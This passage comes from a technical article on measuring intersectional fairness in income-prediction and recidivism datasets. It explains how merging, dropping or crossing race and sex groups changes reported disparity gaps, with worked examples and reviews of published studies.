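| Woman who reports Black and White, not Hispanic | 9 | Dropped | Two or More Races | Multiracial | Not White |
| Lebanese American man who reports White | 1 | White | White | White | White |

The two Mexican American men could have the same job, income and family history, but three of the four studies put them in different groups because they answered the race question differently. All four studies put the Lebanese American man in the White group, so none could detect a disparity affecting people of Middle Eastern origin.

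None of the four groupings crosses race with sex. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) describes three formats for defining groups. The binary format has two groups, one advantaged and one disadvantaged. The intersectional format treats every combination of attributes as a group, which gives 18 groups for RAC1P and SEX. The parallel format measures disparities by race and by sex separately, with nine race groups and two sex groups. Its groups are larger than those in the intersectional format, but it can miss a disparity that affects only Black women.

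Defrance and colleagues built software that measures unfairness in all three formats, so they didn't commit to one. They still merged the smaller race categories before forming any groups, "to maintain statistical power", but don't say which ones. The main text lists the sensitive attributes for ACSIncome as sex, age, marital status and race, while the appendix adds disability. Readers can't work out from the description how many intersectional groups there were.

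Grouping can change which people are in the data, which race feature the model receives, and which groups appear in the table of results. Dropping people changes all three. Merging groups only in the results does not change the model or its predictions, and anyone with the predictions can undo it. Merging codes at the start, as Angelozzi and Arcolezi did, also withholds the original codes from the model, which may change its predictions.

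### How common merging and dropping are

Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, reviewed how fairness researchers used 36 tabular datasets in 142 publications. They counted each use of a dataset in a publication as a separate experiment, for a total of 280. They read the papers, appendices and code to find out which attributes the researchers treated as sensitive and how they prepared them.

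Many experiments were poorly documented. Of the 262 that involved a standard prediction task, 23 (9%) lacked enough information to reconstruct the sensitive attributes, and 41 (16%) lacked enough to reconstruct the outcome. For the features, 98 experiments lacked enough information and Simson and colleagues had to guess in another 34, together half of the total. Code that reproduced the analysis was available for only 108 of the 280 experiments.

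They counted merged and dropped groups for one dataset only, so there is no equivalent figure for all 280 experiments. The dataset was COMPAS, which holds records of people in Broward County, Florida, whom the local courts had scored for their risk of reoffending in 2013 and 2014. It has six race categories: African-American, Asian, Caucasian, Hispanic, Native American and Other. Of the 69 publications that used it, 59 gave enough information to reconstruct how the researchers had handled race:

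| Treatment of race in COMPAS | Publications | Share of the 59 |
|---|---|---|
| Kept all six categories | 1 | 2% |
| Dropped people in some categories | 38 | 64% |
| Merged some categories | 20 | 34% |

Simson and colleagues found eight ways of handling the race categories across 59 publications, 53 of which kept only two groups. When they applied each method to the same version of the dataset, the share of people in each group varied considerably. Asian and Native American people remained separate groups only when researchers kept all six categories.

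The most common treatment in the COMPAS studies kept only African-American and Caucasian people. This makes the comparison clear but leaves out Hispanic, Asian and Native American defendants. Merging everyone except African-American people into "Other" keeps all the records but puts White people in the same comparison group as several minorities. The label "Other" therefore covers different groups in different studies. It can include the White majority in the COMPAS studies, but it is mostly American Indians and Pacific Islanders in the California income data and largely Hispanic in Cruz and Hardt.

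Keeping every category can leave some groups too small to measure reliably. Hsu and colleagues also used COMPAS and kept six groups. The smallest had six training records, and five of those six people had the outcome the model was meant to predict. That group's base rate was 83.3%, compared with 44.7% for the other groups, but changing one person's outcome would move the smallest group's rate by 17 points.

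Simson and colleagues suspect that researchers reduce race to two groups partly because many methods are easier to develop for two groups and partly because methods are easier to rank that way. The restriction in AIF360 supports the first explanation. They also argue that the dropped groups are always the smaller ones because researchers worry, often without saying so, about unstable results. They recommend keeping small groups and reporting the uncertainty.

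Simson and colleagues tested whether such decisions affect conclusions on a dataset of telephone marketing calls by a Portuguese bank. Nine articles had used the dataset in seven different ways. Some treated age as the sensitive attribute, others job or marital status, and those that used age split it into two groups in three different ways. There were also two versions of the dataset. Simson and colleagues trained 13 models under each of the seven set-ups and ranked them, first by predictive performance and then by how equal their error rates were across groups.

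The performance rankings were similar across set-ups, with an average correlation of 0.75. The fairness rankings had an average correlation of only 0.04, so knowing which model was fairest in one set-up was almost no help in predicting which would be fairest in another. Some of this is expected because a model can treat age groups equally and marital-status groups unequally. Noise in the fairness measure could also have changed the rankings. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of redrawing groups within one attribute, but it is good evidence that readers need more than a dataset's name to know what a fairness result refers to.

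The reviewed publications date from 2021 or earlier. A smaller check of papers from 2023 found largely the same practices, apart from the rapid adoption of the Folktables package. Folktables has nine race codes, compared with six in COMPAS. Researchers can still reduce the nine to four or two, as the studies by Cruz and Hardt and by Angelozzi and Arcolezi show.

### Where groups become sparse

Researchers usually merge groups because some are too small to measure. A group's true positive rate is usually the hardest to estimate, since it depends only on the group's high earners in the test data.

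The table below uses the California counts to estimate the scale. It assumes that a one-year file has a fifth as many people as the five-year file, that a fifth of those people are in the test set, and that each group's high earners are split evenly between men and women. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n), the approximate 95% margin for a true positive rate of 50% measured on n people.

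| Group | People in the five-year file | Base rate | High earners in a one-year test set | High earners of each sex | Margin for each sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 412,572 | 50.4% | about 8,320 | about 4,160 | 1.5 points |
| Hispanic | 313,007 | 20.0% | about 2,500 | about 1,250 | 2.8 points |
| Asian | 151,163 | 44.9% | about 2,720 | about 1,360 | 2.7 points |
| Black | 40,764 | 32.7% | about 530 | about 270 | 6.0 points |
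| Multiracial | 23,781 | 37.4% | about 360 | about 180 | 7.3 points |
| Other | 8,910 | 30.4% | about 110 | about 54 | 13.3 points |

The even split usually understates women's margins, because most groups have fewer high-earning women than men. Asian people have a slightly smaller margin than Hispanic people, even though there are half as many of them, because they are more than twice as likely to be high earners. A group's size is therefore a poor guide to how precisely a researcher can measure its true positive rate.

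Even in California, the largest state, splitting the merged "Other" group into codes 3, 4, 5 and 7 and then by sex would spread about 110 high earners over eight groups. The average group would have about 14 high earners and a margin of error of 26 points, and the smallest codes would have far fewer high earners. A 20-point gap between groups this small could easily be noise.

Pooling states helps less than the total number of records suggests. Judging by the training data that Hsu and colleagues used, the test set had about 1,630 people in the merged Native American and Pacific Islander group, of whom about 370 were high earners. Split over eight groups, that is about 47 high earners each, with a margin of error of about 14 points. The national file has nearly five times as many records as these twelve states, but the increase for Native Americans and Pacific Islanders would be smaller because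 they live disproportionately in the West.

In a smaller state, most of the 18 groups have too few high earners to estimate a true positive rate. The Utah sample has 16,337 people, which gives a test set of about 3,270. If Utah had the same share of Native Americans and Pacific Islanders as the twelve western states together, and the same base rate among them, the test set would contain about 75 of them, including about 17 high earners. Dividing those 17 by race code and sex leaves about two per group. In a group with two high earners, one changed prediction would move the true positive rate by 50 percentage points. Utah's population will differ from this average, but not by enough to make these groups large.

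Before choosing groups, a researcher can count the people with each combination of RAC1P and SEX in the test data, separately for those above and below the income threshold. These counts often justify a compromise, such as reporting selection rates for American Indian women in California, who may be numerous enough for that, but true positive rates only for a merged group. Publishing the counts also lets readers see why the researcher merged a group.

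### The 2024 federal race and ethnicity standard

The separate questions on race and Hispanic origin follow a 1997 federal standard set by the Office of Management and Budget. In March 2024 the office replaced the two questions with one, which lets people choose as many of seven categories as apply: American Indian or Alaska Native, Asian, Black or African American, Hispanic or Latino, Middle Eastern or North African, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, and White. The original timetable gave agencies until March 2029 to comply. ACS files up to 2024 still use the separate questions, so the RAC1P and HISP codes apply to all of them.

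If the ACS adopts the combined question, researchers won't be able to reproduce the old groups exactly. A woman who now answers "Hispanic" to one question and "White" to the other could choose both categories or only "Hispanic or Latino". If she chose only "Hispanic or Latino", the file would not contain her race as the old race question recorded it. If she chose both, researchers would have to decide whether to group her with Hispanic people, White people or people who chose several categories.

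The White group would also lose Middle Eastern and North African people, along with many Hispanic people. Simson and colleagues point out that the government has classified Middle Eastern and North African people as White, which makes racial data a poor tool for studying discrimination against them. A separate category would make it possible to study this discrimination for the first time on this task. Hispanic people in California have a low base rate, so the base rate of the remaining White group there would probably rise, and its gap with other groups could widen without any change in anyone's income.

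Researchers can save each person's original RAC1P, SEX and HISP codes with the model's prediction and the true outcome. Others can then recalculate the gaps for different groups, including approximations of the new categories, without retraining the model.

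## How crossing, splitting and merging groups changes the reported gap

The maximum gap is the difference between the highest and the lowest group on a chosen rate. If the predictions stay the same, splitting the groups into finer ones can increase this gap or leave it unchanged, but can't reduce it.

Crossing race with sex splits each race group by sex and each sex group by race, so any result about splitting groups also applies to crossing them.

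### A merged group's rate is an average of its parts

Take a group with n true high earners, made up of k parts. Part j has nⱼ of the high earners, and the model correctly predicts cⱼ of them. The group's true positive rate is

(c₁ + … + cₖ) / n = Σ (nⱼ/n) × (cⱼ/nⱼ).

In the sum, cⱼ/nⱼ is the true positive rate of part j, and the fractions nⱼ/n add up to 1. The group's rate is therefore a weighted average of the rates of its parts, so it can't be above the highest of them or below the lowest.

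Merging groups can't increase the maximum gap. Each merged group's rate lies between the rates of its parts, so the highest rate can't rise and the lowest can't fall. For the same reason, splitting groups can't shrink the gap.

The correct weights depend on the rate:

| Rate | Weight of each part |
|---|---|
| Selection rate | Its share of the group's people |
| True positive rate | Its share of the group's true high earners |
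| False positive rate | Its share of the group's people truly below the threshold |

If the researcher uses survey weights, sums of those weights replace the counts. Using the wrong row of this table gives the wrong rate for the merged group. Suppose half of 8,000 White men and a quarter of 10,000 White women are high earners, and the true positive rates are 80% for the men and 68% for the women. The true positive rate for all White people is (4,000 × 80% + 2,500 × 68%) / 6,500, or 75.4%. Weighting by the number of people instead of the number of high earners would give 73.3%. White women are 56% of the people but only 38% of the high earners, so they count for less in the true positive rate than in the selection rate.

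Morina, Oliinyk and colleagues (2019) proved a version of this result for all three rates in *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems*, building on an earlier proof by Foulds and colleagues for selection rates. They state it for ratios. For example, if no intersectional group's rate is more than 1.25 times another's, the same is true of the single-attribute groups. Their proof also works for differences because it uses the same two facts about the highest and lowest rates.

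Merging groups also averages their base rates. In UCI Adult, 30% of White men and 6% of Black women have a high income, according to Morina and colleagues. Ding and colleagues report about 12% for all Black people. That figure averages over men and women, so the rate for Black men must be above 12%, and a reader who sees only the 12% can't tell how low the rate for Black women is.

Some measures don't average in this way. One is the area under the curve (AUC), where merging groups can widen a gap. AUC is the chance that a model gives a random person above the income threshold a higher score than a random person below it. Suppose a model ranks men perfectly among men and women perfectly among women, but scores every man above every woman. The AUC is 1 for each sex but lower for everyone together, because the model scores low-earning men above high-earning women.

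### One set of predictions, several gaps

The counts in this example are made up. They show how many people in a test set are high earners and how many of those a model correctly predicts to be above the threshold.

| Group | True high earners | Correctly predicted | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 4,000 | 3,200 | 80% |
| White women | 2,500 | 1,700 | 68% |
| Black men | 300 | 198 | 66% |
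| Black women | 300 | 162 | 54% |
| Native American men | 25 | 15 | 60% |
| Native American women | 15 | 6 | 40% |

The next table groups the same people in seven ways. The gaps come from unrounded rates.

| Grouping | Number of groups | Highest rate | Lowest rate | Maximum gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | 1 | 74.0% | 74.0% | 0 |
| Sex | 2 | Men, 78.9% | Women, 66.4% | 12.6 points |
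| White and non-White | 2 | White, 75.4% | Non-White, 59.5% | 15.9 points |
| Three races | 3 | White, 75.4% | Native American, 52.5% | 22.9 points |
| White and non-White, crossed with sex | 4 | White men, 80% | Non-White women, 53.3% | 26.7 points |
| Three races, crossed with sex | 6 | White men, 80% | Native American women, 40% | 40 points |
| Three races, crossed with sex, without the two smallest groups | 4 | White men, 80% | Black women, 54% | 26 points |

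A researcher could truthfully report an equal opportunity gap of 12.6 points or 40 points for this model, depending on how the groups are defined. Readers therefore can't tell which model is fairer by comparing this model's 12.6-point gap with a 40-point gap from another study, unless both studies used the same groups.

The order of the rows is partly guaranteed. Splitting non-White people into Black and Native American people had to give a gap of at least 15.9 points, and crossing the three races with sex had to give a gap at least as large as that of the three races. The four groups in the fifth row also have a larger gap than the three races, but different counts could have reversed that order, because neither grouping is a split of the other.

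The largest increase in the gap, from 26.7 to 40 points, comes from separating 15 Native American women from the group of 300 high-earning non-White women. Black women make up 95% of that group, so its merged rate of 53.3% is close to their own rate of 54%. If the model had identified none of the 15 Native American women as high earners, the merged rate would have been 51.4%, and if it had identified all of them, 56.2%. The four-group gap would therefore be between 23.8 and 28.6 points however the model treated them. The 40-point gap is weak evidence of how the model would treat Native American women in general, because a rate from 15 people is very imprecise, but the merged gap is hardly evidence about them at all.

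Dropping the small groups has a similar effect. Requiring each group to have at least 30 high earners would remove both Native American groups and leave a gap of 26 points.

The rule applies only to the maximum gap. After a split, two subgroups can differ by less than the groups they came from. In this example, White and Black people differ by 15.4 points, but White women and Black men differ by only 2.

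Merging also has a large effect in real ACSIncome data. In the California sample that Pfohl and colleagues used, merging the five groups other than White reduces the largest difference in base rates from 30.4 percentage points to 21.5. The demographic parity gap of a perfect model would fall by the same amount. The merged group's base rate is 28.9%, far below the 44.9% for Asian people and well above the 20.0% for Hispanic people, even though these two groups make up 86% of it.

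### When the rule does not apply

The averaging argument holds only if both tables use the same predictions and test records and count every person. The groups must also be nested, meaning that each finer group lies entirely inside one coarser group.

Retraining the model or using the groups to adjust it violates the first condition, so recoding race before either step could make the gap larger or smaller.

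*Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) uses groups that aren't nested. It predicts income in dollars (on a logarithmic scale) from the 2018 California records and compares the distribution of predictions across groups. One analysis compares White and non-White adults, and another compares White, Black and Asian adults. The second leaves out everyone with another race code, including people who reported Some Other Race or more than one race, so it isn't a finer version of the first.

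Leaving people out in this way can make the gap smaller with three groups than with two, the reverse of the expected order. In the California figures from Pfohl and colleagues, the difference in base rates between White people and everyone else is 21.5 points. When only White, Black and Asian people are included, the largest difference is 17.7 points, between White and Black people. The three-group gap is smaller because Hispanic people, who have the lowest base rate, are left out.

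Recoding Hispanic people as a separate group also breaks the nesting, because the new group includes people from several race codes. Either the gap by race code or the gap by the recoded groups can be larger. Neither can exceed the gap for race crossed with Hispanic origin, because that grouping subdivides both the race codes and the recoded groups.

If a group has no high earners in the test data, its true positive rate is undefined (0 divided by 0). Leaving the group out of the comparison is harmless here, because it has a weight of zero in any average. But software that records the undefined rate as 0% creates a very large false gap.

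### Fairness gerrymandering

If single-attribute gaps understate the gap between intersectional groups, the natural worry is how badly they can do so. The answer is completely. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, describe a population with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, White men and White women. A model selects all the Black men and all the White women, and nobody else. With 100 people in each group, the results are:

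| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 50% |
| White | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The demographic parity gap is zero by race and by sex, but 100 percentage points between the intersectional groups. If all 400 people are high earners, the rates in the table are true positive rates, so the equal opportunity gaps are the same as the demographic parity gaps.

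Kearns and colleagues call this "fairness gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral districts to produce a chosen result. The term covers accidental cases as well as deliberate ones.

*Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) gives an example in which men, women, lighter-skinned people and darker-skinned people all receive positive decisions half of the time. Yet lighter-skinned men and darker-skinned women receive them at a lower rate than darker-skinned men and lighter-skinned women.

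Race disparities can cancel exactly only if they run in opposite directions for men and women. An ordinary model on ACSIncome is unlikely to show this pattern because the gap by race alone is already large. Ding and colleagues found a 14.8-point difference in true positive rates between White and Black people. Dilution is more likely, as in the six-group example, where the gaps by race and by sex are both visible but smaller than the gap between groups defined by both.

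Cancellation is more of a concern after someone has adjusted a model to remove the gaps by race and by sex separately. Any remaining differences between intersectional groups must then cancel out in both the race totals and the sex totals, so they don't show up in either.

Kearns and colleagues, whose measure gives small groups less weight, report that standard machine learning methods can produce similar violations on real data. Their paper has been well known for years, but Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026) write in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* that recent bias audits mostly ignore intersections of attributes.

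### Evidence from real models

*Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan, 2021) reports false negative rates by race, by sex and by the two combined for the same model, which predicts whether law school graduates in an American admissions dataset passed the bar exam. Among graduates who passed, the false negative rate is the share the model predicted would fail. It equals 100% minus the true positive rate, so the gap between two groups is the same size in either measure.

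| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.24% | 1.95% |
| Black | 3.87% | 6.53% |
| Hispanic | 0.72% | 2.68% |
| White | 0.38% | 1.49% |
| All races | 0.63% | 1.74% |

The gap between men and women is 1.1 points. When everyone who isn't White is merged into one group, the rates are 1.02% for White people and 2.58% for the others, a gap of 1.6 points. Among the eight groups defined by both race and sex, the gap is 6.3 points, between Asian women and Black men.

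Women have a lower false negative rate than men overall and within each of the four race groups. Ghosh and colleagues write that this trend "reverses for certain subgroups", but the reversal appears only in comparisons across races, where Black women have a higher rate than White men and Asian men. Someone who knew only the overall rates by sex would wrongly expect Black women to have a lower rate than White men.

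The increase from 1.6 to 6.3 points combines two changes, because the intersectional table adds sex and also has four race groups instead of two. By the averaging result, the rate for all Black people must lie between 3.87% and 6.53%, and the rate for White people is 1.02%. Splitting the merged race group without dividing by sex would therefore widen the gap from 1.6 points to at least 2.8.

The paper gives no margins of error. The lowest rate, 0.24%, equals one error among 417 Asian women. A few more errors would multiply that rate but change the gap only slightly, because the rate for Black men is much higher, at 6.53%.

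Defrance and colleagues measured the disparities of one neural network on the Folktables tasks, using their binary, parallel and intersectional formats. Their main text reports results for ACSPublicCoverage, the task of predicting who has public health insurance, with sex, age and race as the attributes. They measure disparity as the largest difference between any group's rate and the overall rate, as a percentage of the overall rate. Like the maximum gap, this measure can't shrink when groups are split.

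| Furthest group from the overall rate | Two groups | Attributes separately | Attributes crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 4.6% | 17% | 48% |
| True positive rate | 2.1% | 22% | 31% |

These rates are the unadjusted model's mean predicted probabilities, averaged over five random splits of the data into training and test sets.

The model looks close to fair with two groups, but with all combinations, at least one group has an average prediction 48% above or below the overall average. By the averaging result, the last column must be at least as large as the middle one, but the result doesn't determine how much larger. The increase was much greater for the selection rate than for the true positive rate. Some of it may be noise from small groups, although this task has more than a million records and the researchers merged the smaller race categories.

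The two-group column matters because many fairness methods, like the AIF360 toolkit, accept only two groups. Wang and colleagues found that 16 of the 26 widely cited fairness algorithms they reviewed could handle more than two. For a fixed set of predictions, a gap between White and non-White people can't exceed the gap across all nine census codes.

### Estimating an intersectional gap from single-attribute gaps

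When a paper reports only single-attribute results, they give a lower limit on the intersectional gap, which is always at least as large as the largest single-attribute gap. Crossing race with sex in the predictions of Ding and colleagues would therefore give an equal opportunity gap of at least 14.8 points.

An upper limit is harder to set. If a subgroup makes up a share w of a group whose rate is r, the subgroup's rate must lie between (r − (1 − w))/w and r/w, within the limits of 0% and 100%. In the six-group example, the rate for all women is 66.4%, and White women are 89% of the high-earning women, so their rate must be between 62% and 75%. Native American women are only 0.5%, so their rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. Single-attribute results therefore limit the possible rates fairly well for large intersectional groups but don't limit them for small ones.

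Narrower limits require assumptions. Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, measure disparity as the logarithm of the ratio between two groups' rates. They prove that the intersectional disparity is at most the sum of the single-attribute disparities under two conditions:

- The attributes are independent of each other. For race and sex, this means that every race group has the same share of women.
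- The attributes are also independent among people who received the same prediction.

The reasoning is short for selection rates. Let s be the overall selection rate, s_r the rate for race r, and s_x the rate for sex x. By Bayes' rule, the rate for people of race r and sex x is s × P(r, x | selected) / P(r, x). If race and sex are independent both overall and among the selected people, each probability splits into a race part and a sex part, which gives

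selection rate of the intersectional group = s × (s_r / s) × (s_x / s).

Suppose the overall rate is 40%, with 50% for men, 30% for women, 44% for White people and 24% for Black people. The formula gives 55% for White men, 33% for White women, 30% for Black men and 18% for Black women. The ratio between the highest and lowest rates is 55/18, or 3.06, which equals the ratio by sex (1.67) times the ratio by race (1.83). The theorem expresses this as a sum because it uses logarithms, and adding the logarithms of ratios is equivalent to multiplying the ratios. The gaps by sex and by race are each 20 percentage points, and the intersectional gap is 37 points.

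Molina and Loiseau's full conditions are stricter than this example suggests. They also compare rates of not being selected, so race and sex must be independent among unselected people too. The example doesn't meet this condition, because 72% of the unselected men are White, compared with 77% of the unselected women.

With two attributes and a yes-or-no prediction, all the conditions can hold only if the model has no gap on at least one attribute. Suppose that it selects men at a higher rate than women and White people at a higher rate than others, and that race and sex are unrelated within the selected group and within the unselected group. The selected group then has a larger share of men and a larger share of White people than the unselected group. As a result, men in the whole population are more likely than women to be White, which contradicts the first condition.

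Molina and Loiseau acknowledge that the conditions almost never hold. Without them, the sum can be too low. In the six-group example, the highest true positive rate is 1.19 times the lowest by sex and 1.44 times the lowest across the three races. These ratios multiply to 1.71, but the actual ratio between White men and Native American women is 2. Němeček and colleagues describe a similar result in Buolamwini and Gebru's (2018) study of commercial software that classifies faces by gender, where the disparities between the intersectional groups were larger than the sum of the disparities by gender and by skin tone.

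For the general case, Molina and Loiseau add a correction of 2√2 × s*/√δ to the sum, where s* measures how far the data are from the independence conditions and δ is the share of comparisons that the bound may leave out. They set δ to 0.1, so the bound covers at least 90% of randomly drawn pairs of people with the same prediction. The correction is then about 9 times s*. Even an s* of 0.1 multiplies the permitted ratio between groups by about 2.4.

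They tested this on 2.5 million records from the 1990 US census, taking eight attributes at a time, with a model that predicts poverty. The simple sum was reasonably close to the true intersectional disparity on average, but the bounds were loose. The bound can also miss small groups, because the 10% of pairs it leaves out could include every pair involving a group like the 15 Native American women, who are 0.2% of the high earners in the six-group example.

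These methods are for cases with many attributes, where some combinations have no records. With only race and sex, a researcher who has the individual predictions should calculate the intersectional rates directly. The sum is at best a rough guess for readers who don't have the predictions.

### How far to split

Census categories are already merged groups. Le, Angell and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging Data Aggregation Practices*, compared introductory physics test scores for 19 groups of Asian students in the United States. The lowest-scoring group's average after the course was about equal to the highest-scoring group's average before it. A single Asian category hid this difference of roughly one semester of teaching. The study measured test scores rather than a model's predictions, but an average error rate hides differences in the same way, so the Asian code in ACSIncome could also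 hide differences between the groups it combines.

Wang and colleagues recommend evaluating a model on as many demographic groups as are known, even when it is better to train it with fewer. This is sensible advice for finding disparities, but the finest grouping doesn't necessarily give the true gap, because the maximum gap keeps growing as the groups get smaller. If every high earner is a separate group, each group has a true positive rate of 0% or 100%, so any model that correctly identifies at least one high earner and misses another has a gap of 100 points.

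Kearns and colleagues also point out that one could accuse any imperfect model of being unfair to the group of people it misclassified. They therefore allow only groups that a fairly simple rule can define from protected attributes such as race and sex. Groups formed by crossing race with sex easily meet this condition.

Searching the data for badly treated groups widens the reported gap. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) tested a model that detects enlarged hearts in medical images. The true positive rate ranged from 39% to 60% across groups defined by recorded information, and from 10% to 98% across groups that a search algorithm found. The averaging result doesn't explain this difference, because the discovered groups need not be splits of the recorded ones. A search for extreme groups will also tend to find extreme rates. In the group with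 the highest true positive rate, 98.4%, the model also wrongly flagged 98.3% of the people without the condition, so it predicted an enlarged heart for almost everyone.

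## Choosing one number to summarise many groups

Crossing race with sex gives up to 18 true positive rates per model. Researchers who compare several models usually reduce each set of rates to one number, such as the maximum gap. They also use several other summaries, and the choice of summary can change how the models rank.

### Three models under six summaries

Model A in this table has the same true positive rates as the earlier six-group example. Models B and C are invented alternatives, tested on the same people.

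| Group | True high earners | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 4,000 | 80% | 82% | 30% |
| White women | 2,500 | 68% | 60% | 22% |
| Black men | 300 | 66% | 60% | 20% |
| Black women | 300 | 54% | 51% | 16% |
| Native American men | 25 | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Native American women | 15 | 40% | 60% | 13.3% |
| Everyone | 7,140 | 74.0% | 71.9% | 26.1% |

Let r_g be the rate for group g, r the rate for everyone, r_rest the rate for everyone outside group g, and w_g the group's share of the high earners.

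| Summary | Formula | Model A | Model B | Model C | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum gap | highest r_g − lowest r_g | 40 points | 31 points | 16.7 points | C |
| Largest distance from the overall rate | largest \|r_g − r\| | 34.0 points | 20.9 points | 12.8 points | C |
| Largest distance from everyone else | largest \|r_g − r_rest\| | 34.0 points | 22.9 points | 12.8 points | C |
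| Worst group's rate | lowest r_g | 40% | 51% | 13.3% | B |
| Ratio of lowest to highest | lowest r_g / highest r_g | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.44 | B |
| Size-weighted gap | largest w_g × \|r_g − r\| | 3.4 points | 5.6 points | 2.2 points | C |

Model B comes first on two summaries, second on three and last on the size-weighted gap. Model C has the smallest maximum gap even though it misses at least 70% of the high earners in every group. Its detection rates are all low, so they can't differ much. Someone who looked only at the maximum gap would choose model C over model A, which identifies nearly three times as many high earners.

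This is a general weakness of measures that only reward equality. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* that a fairness measure should not encourage knowingly wrong predictions. Demographic parity fails this test, because a researcher who knew everyone's true income could improve the score by making deliberate mistakes. The equal opportunity gap also rewards deliberate mistakes if they affect only the group with the highest rate.

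### What the maximum gap leaves out

The maximum gap depends only on the groups with the highest and lowest rates. Wang and colleagues give an example in which one model has true positive rates of .1, .2 and .8 for three groups, and another has rates of .1, .6 and .8. The maximum gap is .7 for both, but the first model serves two groups badly and the second only one. With 18 groups, the other 16 rates could take any values between the highest and lowest without changing the gap.

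Wang and colleagues mention in passing the alternative of adding up the differences between all pairs of groups. With three groups, this sum is always twice the maximum gap, so it is 1.4 in both cases here and can't distinguish them. It can only add information when there are four or more groups.

The maximum gap also doesn't show which group has the lowest rate. It would stay the same if the rates for Black women and White men were swapped. A researcher who reports only the size of the gap therefore can't show whether an adjusted model still favours the same group as before or has overcorrected and now favours the other.

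### Comparing each group with the average

Measuring each group against the overall rate uses every group, but it treats large and small groups differently. The overall rate is an average that includes the group itself:

r = w_g × r_g + (1 − w_g) × r_rest.

Rearranging this gives

r_g − r = (1 − w_g) × (r_g − r_rest).

Suppose 90% of the high earners belong to one group with a rate of 80%, and the other 10% belong to a group with a rate of 60%. The overall rate is 78%, which is 2 points from the majority's rate and 18 points from the minority's, though the two groups are 20 points apart. Wang and colleagues point out that measures comparing each group with the overall rate will therefore flag minorities far more often. A minority the model favours would stand out just as much as one it disfavours.

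Comparing each group with everyone else avoids this distortion, and in model B it changes which group has the largest gap. Black women are furthest from the overall rate, at 20.9 points, while White men are 10.1 points from it. Compared with everyone else, White men have the largest gap, at 22.9 points, and Black women have a gap of 21.9 points. The drawback is that each group has a different comparison group, which is mostly White women for White men and mostly White men for Black women.

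A fixed reference group solves that problem, and researchers often choose White men. Wang and colleagues warn that this can reinforce the idea that the most privileged group is the norm. They recommend choosing comparisons based on the context, as social scientists do, instead of taking whichever two groups are highest and lowest. For instance, to study whether a model combines disadvantages of race and sex, one could compare Black women with Black men and with White women.

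### Ratios and the four-fifths rule

The gap between 90% and 80% is 10 percentage points, as is the gap between 15% and 5%, but in the second case one group's rate is three times the other's. Ratios capture this difference, and they also have a legal precedent. *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (Foulds, 2019) quotes the four-fifths rule from the 1978 American guidelines on employee selection. Under this rule, federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact.

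Ghosh and colleagues extend this to intersectional groups with the min-max ratio, which divides the lowest group's rate by the highest, so 1 means equality. The ratio depends heavily on whether the researcher counts correct predictions or errors. In their bar exam data, the false negative rates range from 0.24% for Asian women to 6.53% for Black men, a ratio of 0.036, "far from the ideal value of 1". The true positive rates for the same predictions are 99.76% and 93.47%, a ratio of 0.94, which is well above four-fifths.

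Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, deal with this by including every outcome. A model is ε-differentially fair if, for each outcome y and every pair of groups i and j,

e^(−ε) ≤ P(Ŷ = y | G = i) / P(Ŷ = y | G = j) ≤ e^ε.

The smallest ε that satisfies this is the logarithm of the largest ratio between any two groups. An ε of 0 means equality. The four-fifths rule corresponds to an ε of −ln 0.8, or about 0.223, but the rule covers only the favourable outcome.

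Morina and colleagues extended differential fairness to equal opportunity and other measures, according to *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023). If we calculate ε from true positive rates alone, it is 0.69 for model A, 0.47 for model B and 0.81 for model C, so model B is the fairest. If we also include the rates at which each model misses high earners, ε rises to 1.10 for A and 1.00 for B but stays at 0.81 for C, so model C is the fairest. A paper that reports ε should therefore state which outcomes it includes.

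Foulds and colleagues also propose a measure of "bias amplification", the model's ε minus the ε of the true outcomes in the data. In the California sample of Pfohl and colleagues, the base rates of White people (50.4%) and Hispanic people (20.0%) alone give an ε of 0.92. A perfect model would have the same ε and a bias amplification of zero. Foulds and colleagues describe this as the more politically conservative measure, since it uses the inequality in the data as a baseline and counts only what the model adds.

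Ratios are unreliable for very small groups. If a group has two high earners and the model misses both, its true positive rate is zero and ε is infinite. The usual remedy is smoothing, adding a small constant to each count. Adding 1 to both the hits and the misses raises this group's rate to 25% and gives an ε of 1.16 against a large group with a rate of 80%. Adding 0.1 instead gives a rate of 4.5% and an ε of 2.87. In their 2026 paper, Němeček and colleagues note that with many protected attributes the constant determines the value of differential fairness, which makes the measure uninformative. With race and sex alone, this is mainly a risk in small states.

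### Weighting the gap by group size

Kearns and colleagues multiply each group's distance from the overall rate by the group's size. A model meets their standard for selection rates if, for every group,

(share of people in the group) × |group's rate − overall rate| ≤ γ,

where γ is a tolerance that the researcher chooses. For error rates, the weight is the share of all people who belong to the group and also have the relevant true outcome. The table of summaries uses each group's share of the high earners instead, which multiplies every value by the same constant and doesn't change the order.

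The reason for the weight is statistical. If a test set has n high earners, a group with a share w_g has w_g × n of them, and the standard error of its rate is √(r_g(1 − r_g) / (w_g n)). Multiplying by w_g gives

√w_g × √(r_g(1 − r_g) / n),

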